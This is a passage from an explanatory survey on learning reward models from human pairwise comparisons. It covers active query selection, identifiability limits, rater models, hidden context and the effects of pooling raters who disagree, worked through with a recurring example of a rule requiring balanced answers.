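- The raters share one reading and apply it consistently, so that their errors average out.

The last condition excludes mistakes that many raters share, since repeating the question would only reinforce them. When one of these conditions fails, even many more comparisons may not help.

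### Choosing which comparisons to request

In active query selection, the learner chooses which pairs the rater compares. It estimates how much it would learn from a judgment on each of many possible pairs, shows the rater the pair with the highest estimate, updates on the answer, and repeats.

A common measure of how much the learner would gain, used in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), is

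information gain = H(answer) − H(answer, given what the rater wants)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about which option the rater will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner already knew what the rater wanted. In a good comparison, the learner is unsure which option the rater will pick, but a rater with a definite view is sure.

The balance rule shows why both terms matter. With readings A and B equally likely and a 10% error rate, the flat-Earth comparison has a gain of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Between an even and a lopsided answer about taxes, the even one has a 90% chance of winning under either reading, so the gain is 0.47 − 0.47 = 0. The gain is also 0 for two nearly identical answers about the shape of the Earth, because the rater's choice is a coin flip under either reading and both terms equal 1. A learner that ranked comparisons only by how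 uncertain their outcomes were would rank this last pair level with the flat-Earth comparison, although it would learn nothing from the pair.

If the learner can identify the 2% of prompts that separate A from B, it needs about two comparisons instead of the 100 needed with random sampling. To identify them, it must already have both readings as candidates and be able to predict what each implies. A language model could help by writing suitable prompts, much as Zhang and colleagues had models write requests that force a choice between two values.

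In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested a targeted method of this kind on robots. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee but neglects one consideration, such as how close the cup gets to people. The robot infers from the demonstrations which considerations the person neglected, then asks for comparisons between movements that differ on them. In simulations, this method outperformed standard active selection by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. In a study with twelve people, telling participants which consideration to focus on also helped. However, the participants knew all four considerations from the start, so the comparisons were needed only to resolve residual uncertainty about how much each one mattered.

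Results for language models are more mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting pairs had little or no benefit over random sampling when training models of up to 7 billion parameters, although each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that the selection method mattered a great deal. Fine-tuning a model on the most uncertain pairs worked worse than fine-tuning on random ones. Pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked much better, and matched or beat other methods with as little as one sixth of the data. A language model supplied the labels in both studies, so the results may differ with human raters.

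Neither study tested whether active selection helps to choose between readings of a rule. Both aimed to improve answers in general, and a large share of random pairs are probably useful for that. Active selection should matter more when only 2% of prompts are informative, but it would have to target prompts on which the readings disagree rather than those where quality is uncertain.

### The backflip experiment

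In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. This is the best-known demonstration of how much comparisons can achieve. People can easily recognise a good backflip, but it would be hard to write a formula that rewards one.

The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices while training the robot to score well on it, and kept collecting comparisons as the robot improved. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright. If every comparison had produced an error-free choice between two clips, the choices would have contained at most 900 bits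 of information, about as much as 112 characters of ordinary computer text.

The system also used an early form of active selection. The researchers trained three reward models, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some other tasks it worked worse than picking pairs at random.

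Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people found it easier to give consistent comparisons. In tests with simulated feedback, comparisons also worked much better than scores for robot movement, but neither format was consistently better for Atari games.

The 900 comparisons were enough to convey a fairly complex goal to a learner that started with no information about it. But the researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves and already knew which behaviour they wanted. If the instruction had been just "do a flip", their choices would still have settled whether the robot should flip backwards or forwards, because they had a direction in mind. The experiment did not test what happens when raters have different directions in mind or have not chosen one.

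## What would comparisons leave open even with unlimited data?

Even unlimited comparisons do not identify a single reward function. Many of the remaining differences between reward functions do not affect how a model behaves. Differences that matter arise when the learner's candidates do not include the correct interpretation of the specification, when no prompt in the data distinguishes between interpretations, when raters share a mistake, or when a rule concerns all of a model's answers taken together.

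### Rewards that fit the data equally well

A reward function is only partially identifiable when several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data a developer collects. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out the extent of this problem for several kinds of data, including comparisons. They call the property "ambiguity", but it differs from specification ambiguity. A rule can have a single agreed reading while the reward function behind it remains partially identifiable, and comparisons could fully determine a reward function while the written rule still had two readings.

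In chatbot training, the simplest thing that comparisons leave open is a bonus that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to every answer about taxes and subtracts 5 from every answer about the shape of the Earth. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the bonus cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula and no comparison could reveal it. The bonus is harmless in training because training changes the model's answers and has no effect on which prompts it receives. It would matter only if the developer compared scores across prompts, for example to find the topics on which the model does worst.

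Skalse and colleagues study tasks with many steps, such as controlling a robot. Each action moves the robot from one state to another and earns a reward. A person compares two whole sequences of steps and is more likely to pick the one with the higher total, following a formula like Bradley-Terry. Unlimited comparisons of this kind leave two sorts of change undetected. One is any change to the reward for steps that can never occur. The other is called potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

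γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot earns an extra point for crouching and loses it when it stands up. Over a whole sequence these changes cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state. If that term is the same for every starting state, all the totals shift equally and every comparison stays the same. If people can compare clips that start anywhere and differ in length, their comparisons can reveal potential shaping too.

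The remaining differences are harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. Potential shaping is harmless because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Changes to the rewards for impossible steps are harmless as long as those steps remain impossible. Most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues examined are good enough for finding the best behaviour in a fixed environment, with the notable exception of error-free comparisons.

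Raters' errors help show how much better one option is than another. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters pick the better option more often when the gap between the two is larger, so the frequency of their choices reveals the size of the gap. If raters never made errors, their choices would reveal only the order of the options.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example of why the size of the difference between scores matters, and it can be adapted to a chatbot. Suppose a model does not know the answer to a question but has a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A wrong guess scores −1, admitting ignorance scores 0, and a right guess scores either 1.1 or 0.9. If a right guess scores 1.1, guessing is worth 0.05 on average and the model should guess. If it scores 0.9, guessing is worth −0.05 on average and the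 model should admit that it doesn't know. A rater who never errs ranks the three answers in the same order in both cases, so a developer can't tell from their choices whether the model should guess. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula prefers the right guess to the admission 75% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second, so a developer with enough comparisons could tell the two cases apart.

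This works only if errors become rarer as the gap grows. If raters err on 10% of comparisons regardless of the gap, they pick the right guess 90% of the time in both cases, and the comparisons again don't reveal the size of the gap.

### The assumed model of the rater

Skalse and colleagues assume the learner knows how people choose, but Knox and colleagues show that the same choices can imply different rewards depending on how the learner assumes people choose. Most researchers assume people compare two clips by partial return, which is the total reward earned within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare them by regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best the agent could have done.

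In one example, a clip ends while a car is speeding towards a brick wall. In the other clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet. The second has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it. A learner that assumed people prefer the clip with the higher partial return would then have to infer that scraping a wall is better than not scraping it.

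Unlimited comparisons always identify the best behaviour if people choose by regret and the learner knows this, but they may not if people choose by partial return. Suppose a robot in a maze loses 1 point for each step until it exits. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but each step now earns 1 point, so the best plan is never to leave the maze. Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from online workers for a simple delivery game. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and the rewards inferred by assuming regret led to better behaviour.

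The two assumptions are equivalent when raters compare single chatbot answers, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, but they can differ in a longer conversation. Suppose a model responds to a question about taxes with the case for an increase and offers to give the case against it next. A rater who judges only the text on the screen will find the response one-sided, while one who considers how the conversation is likely to continue may find it balanced. Both raters could hold reading A (equal space), but a developer who is wrong about how they judge will misinterpret their choices.

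### When the right reading is missing

Suppose the learner considers only reading A and reading B (space in proportion to the evidence), but the raters hold reading C, which forbids taking sides. The raters compare two answers to a question where the evidence favours one side by two to one. The first answer gives each side three sentences and then declares a winner. The second gives the stronger side four sentences and the weaker side two, and the raters pick it because it declares no winner.

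The learner cannot represent the raters' reason for choosing the uneven answer. Under reading A, raters should pick the even answer, and under reading B they should pick the uneven one, so the learner takes the choice as evidence for B. If it assumes a 10% error rate, each such choice multiplies the odds in favour of B by 9, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion. More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong reading. A model trained on B would also be free to declare winners, which is what the raters objected to.

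Other comparisons could expose the mistake. Suppose two answers divide the space identically, but only one has a verdict. Under readings A and B, raters should split evenly between them, but these raters will nearly always choose the answer without the verdict. A developer who checks the predictions will see that neither reading fits and that another is missing, though somebody still has to think of reading C.

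Real reward models are large neural networks and aren't limited to two hand-written readings. With enough varied comparisons, one could learn to penalise verdicts even if nobody had listed reading C. But a standard reward model scores each answer separately, so it cannot represent a reading that concerns many answers at once.

### When the deciding cases are missing

Even if the learner has all the right candidates, more comparisons won't change the odds between A and B unless some of them cover cases where the two differ. A reward model trained only on questions like the one about taxes will still score answers about the shape of the Earth. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a learner faces situations very unlike its data, the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's built-in tendencies. The scores would then reflect the network and its earlier training more than what the raters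 meant.

Even having the right prompt in the data may not be enough, because the answers that raters compare usually come from the model itself. If the model never writes an answer that gives half its space to the case for a flat Earth, raters won't see the answer that reading A requires. If further training later makes the model more even-handed in general, it might start to produce such answers, and the reward model would have to score them without relevant evidence.

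The problem is worse for learning from demonstrations, where the learner watches somebody do the task. Skalse and colleagues prove that if actions have different effects in the new environment, the learner could assign those actions any average reward there. Comparisons constrain the reward more tightly, so this result does not apply to them.

Missing cases are easier to fix than missing readings. A developer can write a half-and-half answer to the flat-Earth prompt by hand and add it to the data, but has no reason to do so without first noticing that A and B conflict on that prompt.

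### When feedback is wrong in some contexts

Raters may also share a mistake about one kind of question. For example, they might judge most topics well but favour confident answers over careful ones on medical questions. The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives a lower bound on the number of comparisons a learner needs when feedback is faulty in some contexts.

In the set-up, two reward functions disagree about a share α of contexts. In those contexts, raters' choices differ from a coin flip by a small amount ε, and elsewhere the choices are pure coin flips. Let c be the cost of settling on the wrong reward function. Whatever method the learner uses, after n comparisons its expected loss under the less favourable of the two reward functions is at least

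(c / 4) × e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε), or about 8ε² when ε is small

The number of comparisons needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/(αε²). Suppose the disputed contexts make up 2% of prompts and choices in those contexts split 60 to 40, so ε is 0.1. Reducing the expected loss to 1% of c takes at least about 2,000 comparisons. Halving α doubles this number, and halving ε roughly quadruples it.

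The learner does much better if something flags the disputed contexts, because it can then ask raters only about flagged prompts and follow the majority. Gaikwad calculates that about 230 human judgments are then enough to reach the same 1%, although the developer has to go through about 11,500 prompts to find that many flagged ones. Without flags, a learner that took a majority over all its labels would need about 576,000 judgments for the same guarantee, because the coin flips dilute the signal.

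However, the formula does not fit the feedback that the paper describes. Gaikwad supposes that raters usually favour the better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other. In one world, say, the round-Earth answer is better and raters pick it 60% of the time. In the other, the half-and-half answer is better, but raters are wrong 60% of the time, so they pick the round-Earth answer just as often. The two worlds produce identical data, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. The formula holds if raters lean slightly towards the better answer in both worlds, which makes it a bound for weak feedback, and misleading feedback is worse.

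Flags are also less useful when feedback is misleading. The developer then has to handle the flagged prompts differently, such as by sending them to specialists. If the flag also shows that raters are wrong more often than right on those prompts, the developer can reverse their choices. But when raters have misread the rule, whoever flags the prompts must already know the correct reading.

### A fourth reading of the balance rule

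The balance rule can also be read as a rule about all of a model's answers together:

- Reading D: favour each side equally often across all answers.

Under reading D, a single answer may lean to one side as long as other answers balance it. This reading is natural for requests that have no neutral answer, such as "Give me one good argument about taxing the wealthy". Anthropic's aim of treating opposing political views with equal depth partly fits this reading. Checking that aim requires comparing the answer to a request from one side with the answer to the matching request from the other.

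*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Bailey Flanigan and Michelle Si, studies what comparisons can reveal about rules like this. In their model, a person has several priorities, with weights that add up to 1. Each priority ranks whole decision rules, which specify what the system does in every case.

A priority is separable if what it favours in one case does not depend on what the system does in other cases. The proofs use a stricter version, in which the strength of the preference must not depend on other cases either. Accuracy is separable, since an answer about taxes is accurate or inaccurate whatever the model writes about immigration. Reading D is inseparable, as are many ideas of fairness, such as giving each group a proportionate share of some benefit or treating similar people alike. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley-Terry and similar models are the special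 case in which every priority is separable and nobody is ever undecided.

An example adapted from one of theirs shows what happens outside that special case. Suppose a model receives only two requests, one for an argument about taxes and one about immigration, and each answer leans left or right. A rater puts a weight of 0.9 on reading D and 0.1 on a slight liking for left-leaning arguments.

| Tax answer | Immigration answer | Reading D | Liking for left-leaning arguments | Weighted total |
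|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Left | Right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Right | Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rater now has to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument about taxes. Reading D favours whichever argument leans the opposite way from the immigration answer, by the same amount in either case. The comparison does not include the immigration answer, so the rater has to allow for it leaning either way. If they consider both equally likely, reading D gives them no reason to pick either argument, and the slight liking for left-leaning arguments determines their choice. The same happens with the request about immigration.

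A standard reward model will therefore learn that left-leaning arguments are better, and the trained model will lean left every time. The trained model's total is 0.10, compared with 0.95 for the best rule and 0 for the worst. The less the rater cares about left-leaning arguments, the closer this outcome is to the worst possible one.

Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable when, in every comparison, half of the possible backgrounds favour one option and half favour the other by the same amount. They prove that case-by-case comparisons cannot reveal such a priority, because removing it from the model of the rater only changes how noisy the choices appear. The rater in the example looks just like someone who cares only about left-leaning arguments and chooses rather carelessly. The comparisons are compatible with any weight on reading D from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A better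 learning method would not help, even if it included reading D as a possibility from the start.

Some inseparable priorities do affect the rater's choices, but a standard learner infers the wrong rule from them. Suppose the rater wants 55% of answers to lean left and 45% to lean right. With two requests, the best rule is still one answer of each kind. But two right-leaning answers would be a little worse than two left-leaning ones, so replacing one of them brings a slightly larger gain. A rater who averages over the possible answers to the other request will therefore choose the left-leaning argument somewhat more often on both requests. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by scoring left-leaning answers higher, which implies that answers should always lean left. That is nearly the worst rule for this rater.

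### How far the result reaches

The proof covers every perfectly inseparable priority. The worked examples have only two cases, but for reading D the problem remains with more. With a thousand requests, the strength of the preference varies with the background, so D no longer meets the strict definition. But every background has a mirror image in which each of the other answers leans the opposite way, and there D favours the other option by exactly the same amount. The reasons still cancel, which is all the proof requires.

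They do not cancel if a neutral answer is available. Suppose a left-leaning answer counts as +1, a right-leaning one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, and reading D penalises the square of the total. Averaged over the three possible immigration answers, a neutral answer about taxes scores 1 point better than a left-leaning one. The reward model would learn to prefer neutral answers, and a model that is always neutral also satisfies reading D. The reward model would have learned the wrong reading, much closer to A than to D, but this would do little harm except on requests that have no neutral answer.

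The most doubtful assumption is that raters weigh all possible backgrounds alike. This is fairly plausible for paid workers who see isolated prompts and know little about the model's other answers, but much less plausible for someone who uses the model every day. If they have noticed that its arguments mostly lean left, they may choose right-leaning ones to compensate, and reading D then does affect the data. But a standard reward model would treat these choices as evidence of a preference for right-leaning arguments, and training could make the model lean right. To interpret the choices correctly, the learner would have to account for both reading D and the rater's beliefs about the model's other answers.

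### Comparing whole sets of answers

The impossibility result applies only to comparisons within a single case. If the rater in the example compared whole rows of the table, they would choose one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer over two left-leaning ones, because the mixed pair totals 0.95 and the other 0.10. Flanigan and Si define preferences between whole rules this way, and conclude that learning perfectly inseparable priorities requires richer questions than the usual ones.

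So the result would not apply to comparisons between sets of answers, but these could take too much reading. A rater can easily see that a set of 20 answers all lean left, but distinguishing a model that leans left 55% of the time from one that is even takes about 400 answers, the number at which the five-point gap is twice the standard error. Reading two sets of 400 answers for one comparison is impractical. A developer could label each answer's lean automatically and show raters only the totals, but would first have to suspect that the totals matter.

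The reward model would also have to score whole batches of answers, because no scoring of individual answers can put both mixed rows of the table above both uniform ones. Left-right scores above left-left only if the right-leaning immigration answer scores more than the left-leaning one, but right-left scores above right-right only if it scores less.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words, then using comparisons to learn the weights. This would correct the misreading in the 55% example, because a learner that knew about the priority could work out its effect on each choice. But even this learner could not recover the weight of a priority that leaves no trace in ordinary comparisons.

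### Letting people say that they are undecided

Flanigan and Si also used simulations to study people who cannot decide. They distinguish conflict, where strong reasons point both ways, from indifference, where there is little reason either way. Indecision seems to be common. In interviews they examined, 20 people each made three choices about who should receive a kidney, and 18 showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth. Eight did so on at least two choices.

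In the simulations, a person compares candidates who differ on five features, and the learner estimates how much weight the person gives each feature. The researchers first forced undecided people to choose. Some flipped a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some picked the candidate most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. The resulting loss was small in a typical decision, at 0.5% to 2.6% of the difference between the best and worst choices, but in the worst decision it was 17% to 39% of the largest possible difference.

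The researchers then let the simulated people answer that they were undecided. With a moderate tendency towards indecision, the error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale with a maximum of 2, and reached 0.014 after 100. When the simulated people were forced to choose, the error was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though they resolved their indecision exactly as the learner assumed. Discarding the undecided answers left an error of 0.34. Asking whether they felt conflict or indifference helped hardly more than letting them answer "undecided".

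Allowing people to answer "undecided" can reveal more about their preferences than a forced choice. Suppose a person weighs accuracy against brevity, with weights that sum to 1, and one answer is better on accuracy by as much as the other is better on brevity. A forced choice reveals only whether the weight on accuracy is above or below 0.5. If the person instead says "undecided" whenever the two weights differ by less than 0.25, that response places the weight on accuracy between 0.375 and 0.625. A definite choice also becomes more informative, because it places the weight above 0.625 or below 0.375.

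These gains may be smaller in practice. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, while real raters might press "undecided" to save effort. The learner also chose which questions to ask, and undecided answers may be less useful when questions are random. Forced choices did better in the tests where the simulated people were most prone to indecision, but only because those people could still resolve every conflict without bias.

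The simulated people had only separable priorities over features that the learner already knew, so the faster learning applies to residual uncertainty, not to the choice between readings. Letting raters answer "undecided" might still limit the damage from a reading like D. The rater in the example has only a slight preference to go on when asked to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument about taxes. If they could answer "undecided", the reward model would be less likely to learn that preference as a rule.

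## What happens when raters disagree about the rule or are undecided?

When raters interpret a rule differently, a standard reward model blends their choices into a single score. Developers cannot tell from the score alone that the raters disagreed about the rule, and the score can favour the minority's answer. Whether it should settle what the rule means depends on why the developer consulted the raters.

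### One score for two readings

Suppose raters compare two answers to "Is the Earth flat?" and make no errors. One answer gives each side equal space, as reading A requires, and the other says the Earth is round, as reading B (space in proportion to the evidence) requires. If half of the raters hold each reading, each answer wins half of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a win rate p into a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)), so the reward model learns a difference of 0. If 60% of the raters hold reading B, it learns a difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the round-Earth answer.

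Nobody could tell from either number that the raters hold two different readings. The reward model would learn the same 0 from raters who clicked at random, and the same 0.41 from raters who all hold reading B but pick the wrong answer 40% of the time. Further training treats these cases alike. A difference of 0.41 moves the model slightly towards the round-Earth answer, as it would if every rater slightly preferred it, although 40% of the raters think it breaks the rule.

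Recording who made each choice would help distinguish raters who disagree about the rule from raters who are undecided. If each rater judges two prompts that separate A from B, raters with firm readings will choose consistently, while undecided raters who pick the round-Earth side at random 60% of the time will split their two choices 48% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes sorting people into groups as hopeless when there are no such records and perhaps only one comparison from each person.

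Comparisons among three answers give weaker evidence of the disagreement. If a third answer gives the flat Earth a quarter of its space, raters who hold A and raters who hold B both rank it between the other two, but in opposite orders. Every pair then splits 60 to 40, which the Bradley-Terry formula cannot reproduce. Under that formula, if one answer beats a second at odds of 1.5 to 1, and the second beats a third at the same odds, the first should beat the third at 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a type of model can fit each individual's choices without fitting the population's. A developer who checked the fit would see that something was wrong but could not identify the cause, because a single group that erred on 40% of comparisons, however different the answers were, would produce the same data.

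### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model does not receive, such as a rater's income or interpretation of the instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the alternatives.

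Borda count can overturn a majority. In the table below, 60% of raters hold reading B and 40% hold reading A. Most of the third answer is the case for a flat Earth.

| Answer | Space for the flat Earth | Rank under A | Rank under B | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-Earth | 5% | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Half-and-half | 50% | 1 | 2 | 70% |
| Mostly flat-Earth | 75% | 2 | 3 | 20% |

The reward model ranks the half-and-half answer first, although 60% of raters prefer the round-Earth answer to it. This happens because raters always prefer the half-and-half answer to the mostly flat-Earth one. If the data had included only the round-Earth and half-and-half answers, the reward model would have favoured the round-Earth answer. Including the mostly flat-Earth answer therefore changes which reading of the rule appears to win, even though nobody ranks that answer first.

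Raters who understood this would have a reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this is a known weakness of Borda count. If raters who hold B pretended to prefer the mostly flat-Earth answer to the half-and-half one, the half-and-half answer's average would fall to 40% and the round-Earth answer would win.

The main example in Siththaranjan and colleagues concerns how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A chatbot for college applicants asks its users, most of them from well-off families, whether they want to read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Most would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This helps the majority slightly but hurts poorer students a great deal. When the data omits context that affects people's preferences, such as family income, no method can always recover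 the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The researchers also built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested them on a public Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and half record which was more harmless. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model trained only on helpfulness and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness. The figure fell to 53% when it trained on both without labels showing which criterion applied. A developer can therefore detect mixed criteria. But inconsistent raters also widen the range of scores, and a developer can't tell from a figure like 53% how many readings there are or what they are.

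A cautious developer can reward each answer based on the low end of its score range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, and one of the cautious versions did so 13% of the time. For the balance rule, the same caution would favour answers that neither group strongly dislikes. That may be a good compromise, but the developer still wouldn't know which reading is correct.

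### How much does pooling cost?

Gölz and colleagues use a ratio they call distortion to measure the damage from pooling different people's preferences. It is the highest average satisfaction a model could give its users, divided by the average it gives after training. A distortion of 2 means that average satisfaction is half of what was possible.

In their set-up, satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and a number β determines how reliably people choose the option they like better. At β = 5, a person picks the better option 99% of the time when the gap is as large as possible and 73% of the time when it is 0.2. If each person gives one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

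(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for some population of users. At β = 5 this comes to about 2.5, so in the worst case users get only about 40% of the possible satisfaction. The loss remains with unlimited data because the chance of picking an option does not rise in proportion to how much better it is, so adding up choices is different from adding up satisfaction.

When training limits drift from the starting model, the worst-case distortion of standard RLHF grows exponentially with β, while an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback stays close to the lower bound. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the starting model tends to write, rather than to RLHF itself. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) Without the mismatch, and with a cap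 on extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate. So developers have good reason to collect comparisons on their own model's answers.

These are worst-case results, and the typical loss may be much smaller. They also concern how well a model satisfies people's preferences, so a model with no distortion could still follow a reading of the balance rule that its author never intended.

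### Fixing the reading first

In the two-step method of Pitis and colleagues, the context is stated before anyone compares answers, so different readings aren't pooled. If the developer asks raters to judge by reading B, even those who prefer A should pick the round-Earth answer. With a 10% error rate, the learned difference would be ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of 0.41. If raters judged by reading A, it would be −2.2. The developer can keep both results and choose between them openly.

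The method works only if the judge uses the stated context. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right answer 90% of the time when it received the criterion and 50% when it did not. It was less reliable when the context contradicted its usual preferences. The researchers took comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge chatbots, and told models to rate poor answers above good ones. GPT-4 Turbo still picked the answer people had originally chosen 39% of the time, and the researchers' own small model did so 52% of the time.

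Finding the right context proved harder than applying it. For 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, the researchers had GPT-4 guess a context from the prompt and the two answers. This raised their model's agreement with people's choices only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had picked, agreement rose to 90.9%, though contexts written with that knowledge partly reveal the choice. These figures describe models from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. The difficulty does not depend on the model, however, because a prompt and two answers often contain too little information to identify the reading the person had in mind.

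### What are the raters for?

Someone still has to choose which reading of the rule to use. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles raters can play in that choice: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, or exercising authority.

Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI took this approach in 2022, using 75% agreement with its researchers as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. The researchers also answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Comparisons can help show what a rule means if the designers have a meaning in mind. A 60/40 split then shows that some raters have misunderstood the rule, and asking the designers is a better way to find out which ones than taking a majority vote. If the designers are undecided, the raters have no judgment to extend, and their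 choices may settle the rule by accident.

Raters can instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because the company mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. If the balance rule means whatever the public would take it to mean, comparisons can again help discover its meaning, but a 60/40 split would then show that the public is divided. Coyne recommends that developers keep the percentages when they want evidence of a community's views, and considers a majority verdict more defensible for facts. If 101 raters each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a fact, their majority is right about 98% of the time. This reasoning applies to interpretations of a rule only if one of them is correct regardless of what the raters think.

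Raters' comparisons can decide what a rule means only if the raters have authority. People with authority give a developer a reason to act because of who they are, and they can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority. A random or representative group might, if the developer had agreed to give it that role. Even then, a vote for the round-Earth answer decides only one case. To decide the rule, the group would have to vote on the possible readings of it, or on enough cases to settle every question about what it means.

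Developers cannot coherently treat the same raters as both extensions of themselves and an independent authority. If a company removes raters who disagree with it, the remaining raters do not give its decisions public legitimacy. Coyne warns that a company could use such a process to appear less responsible for its own choices. Many instructions also leave the rater's role unclear, so one rater may apply company policy while another gives a personal opinion, and this difference becomes hidden context too.

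Coyne suggests giving raters different roles for different questions. They would provide evidence about factual accuracy, but would have authority over whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy, even one with a factual answer, such as who won the 2020 US election. The balance rule involves both kinds of question, because evidence shows that the Earth is round but does not alone determine how much space a chatbot should give to people who deny it.

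### Preferred plans and helpful plans

Raters can also judge poorly when the criterion is clear. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. Each of the 300 questions had two plans. People first picked the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, then received one of the two at random. The researchers recorded 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan, and estimated which plan worked better after adjusting for people's skill.

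The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models and an AI agent that tried the plans also identified the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time. Personal differences do not seem to explain the mismatch between preference and helpfulness, since people generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked.

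One question asked how many three-point shots a basketball player averaged per game. Most people preferred a plan that began with the season's total points, perhaps because it looked familiar. Only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly on the first attempt, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan, which worked per game from the start. People found other flaws only when they used a plan, such as a web search that led to an irrelevant page.

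The study may overstate the problem somewhat. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the estimates of which plan was better are noisy, and the plans in some pairs may have been about equally good. Still, it shows that settling what "helpful" means does not ensure that raters can recognise what is helpful. Balepur and colleagues recommend feedback from people who have used an answer. *RLHS* (2025) reports better results from a related method, in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge. If the balance rule is meant to help readers understand a dispute, a developer could test what readers know after reading each answer.

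### Settling a rule by majority

When no fact settles which reading of a rule is correct, a developer could adopt the one that most raters favour. With two options, a majority vote produces a result unless there is a tie, and it gives each rater equal influence. Coyne calls it the default way of settling disagreements, and notes that many people think it gives even the losers a reason to accept the outcome. That reason is stronger when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote may win another.

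This last condition fails for the balance rule. If 40% of raters hold reading A, they will lose on every prompt where A and B conflict, however many votes are held. A majority vote also ignores how much people care, which harms the poorer students in the Pell Grant example. Raters who think they are checking quality have not agreed to take part in a vote.

The outcome can also depend on whether people vote on cases or on readings. Suppose three raters disagree about both parts of the rule "Give balanced answers on contested questions":

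| | Is the Earth's shape contested? | What does "balanced" mean? | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Equal space | Half-and-half |
| Rater 2 | Yes | Space by evidence | Round-Earth |
| Rater 3 | No | Equal space | Round-Earth |
| Majority | Yes | Equal space | Round-Earth |

If the raters vote on each part of the rule separately, the majority views together require the half-and-half answer, but the round-Earth answer wins if they compare the answers directly. This happens because only rater 1 accepts both majority views, so only rater 1 prefers the half-and-half answer. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when several judges decide a case together. Comparisons collect only the votes in the last column, so the developer would not learn that separate votes on the two parts would have led to the other answer.

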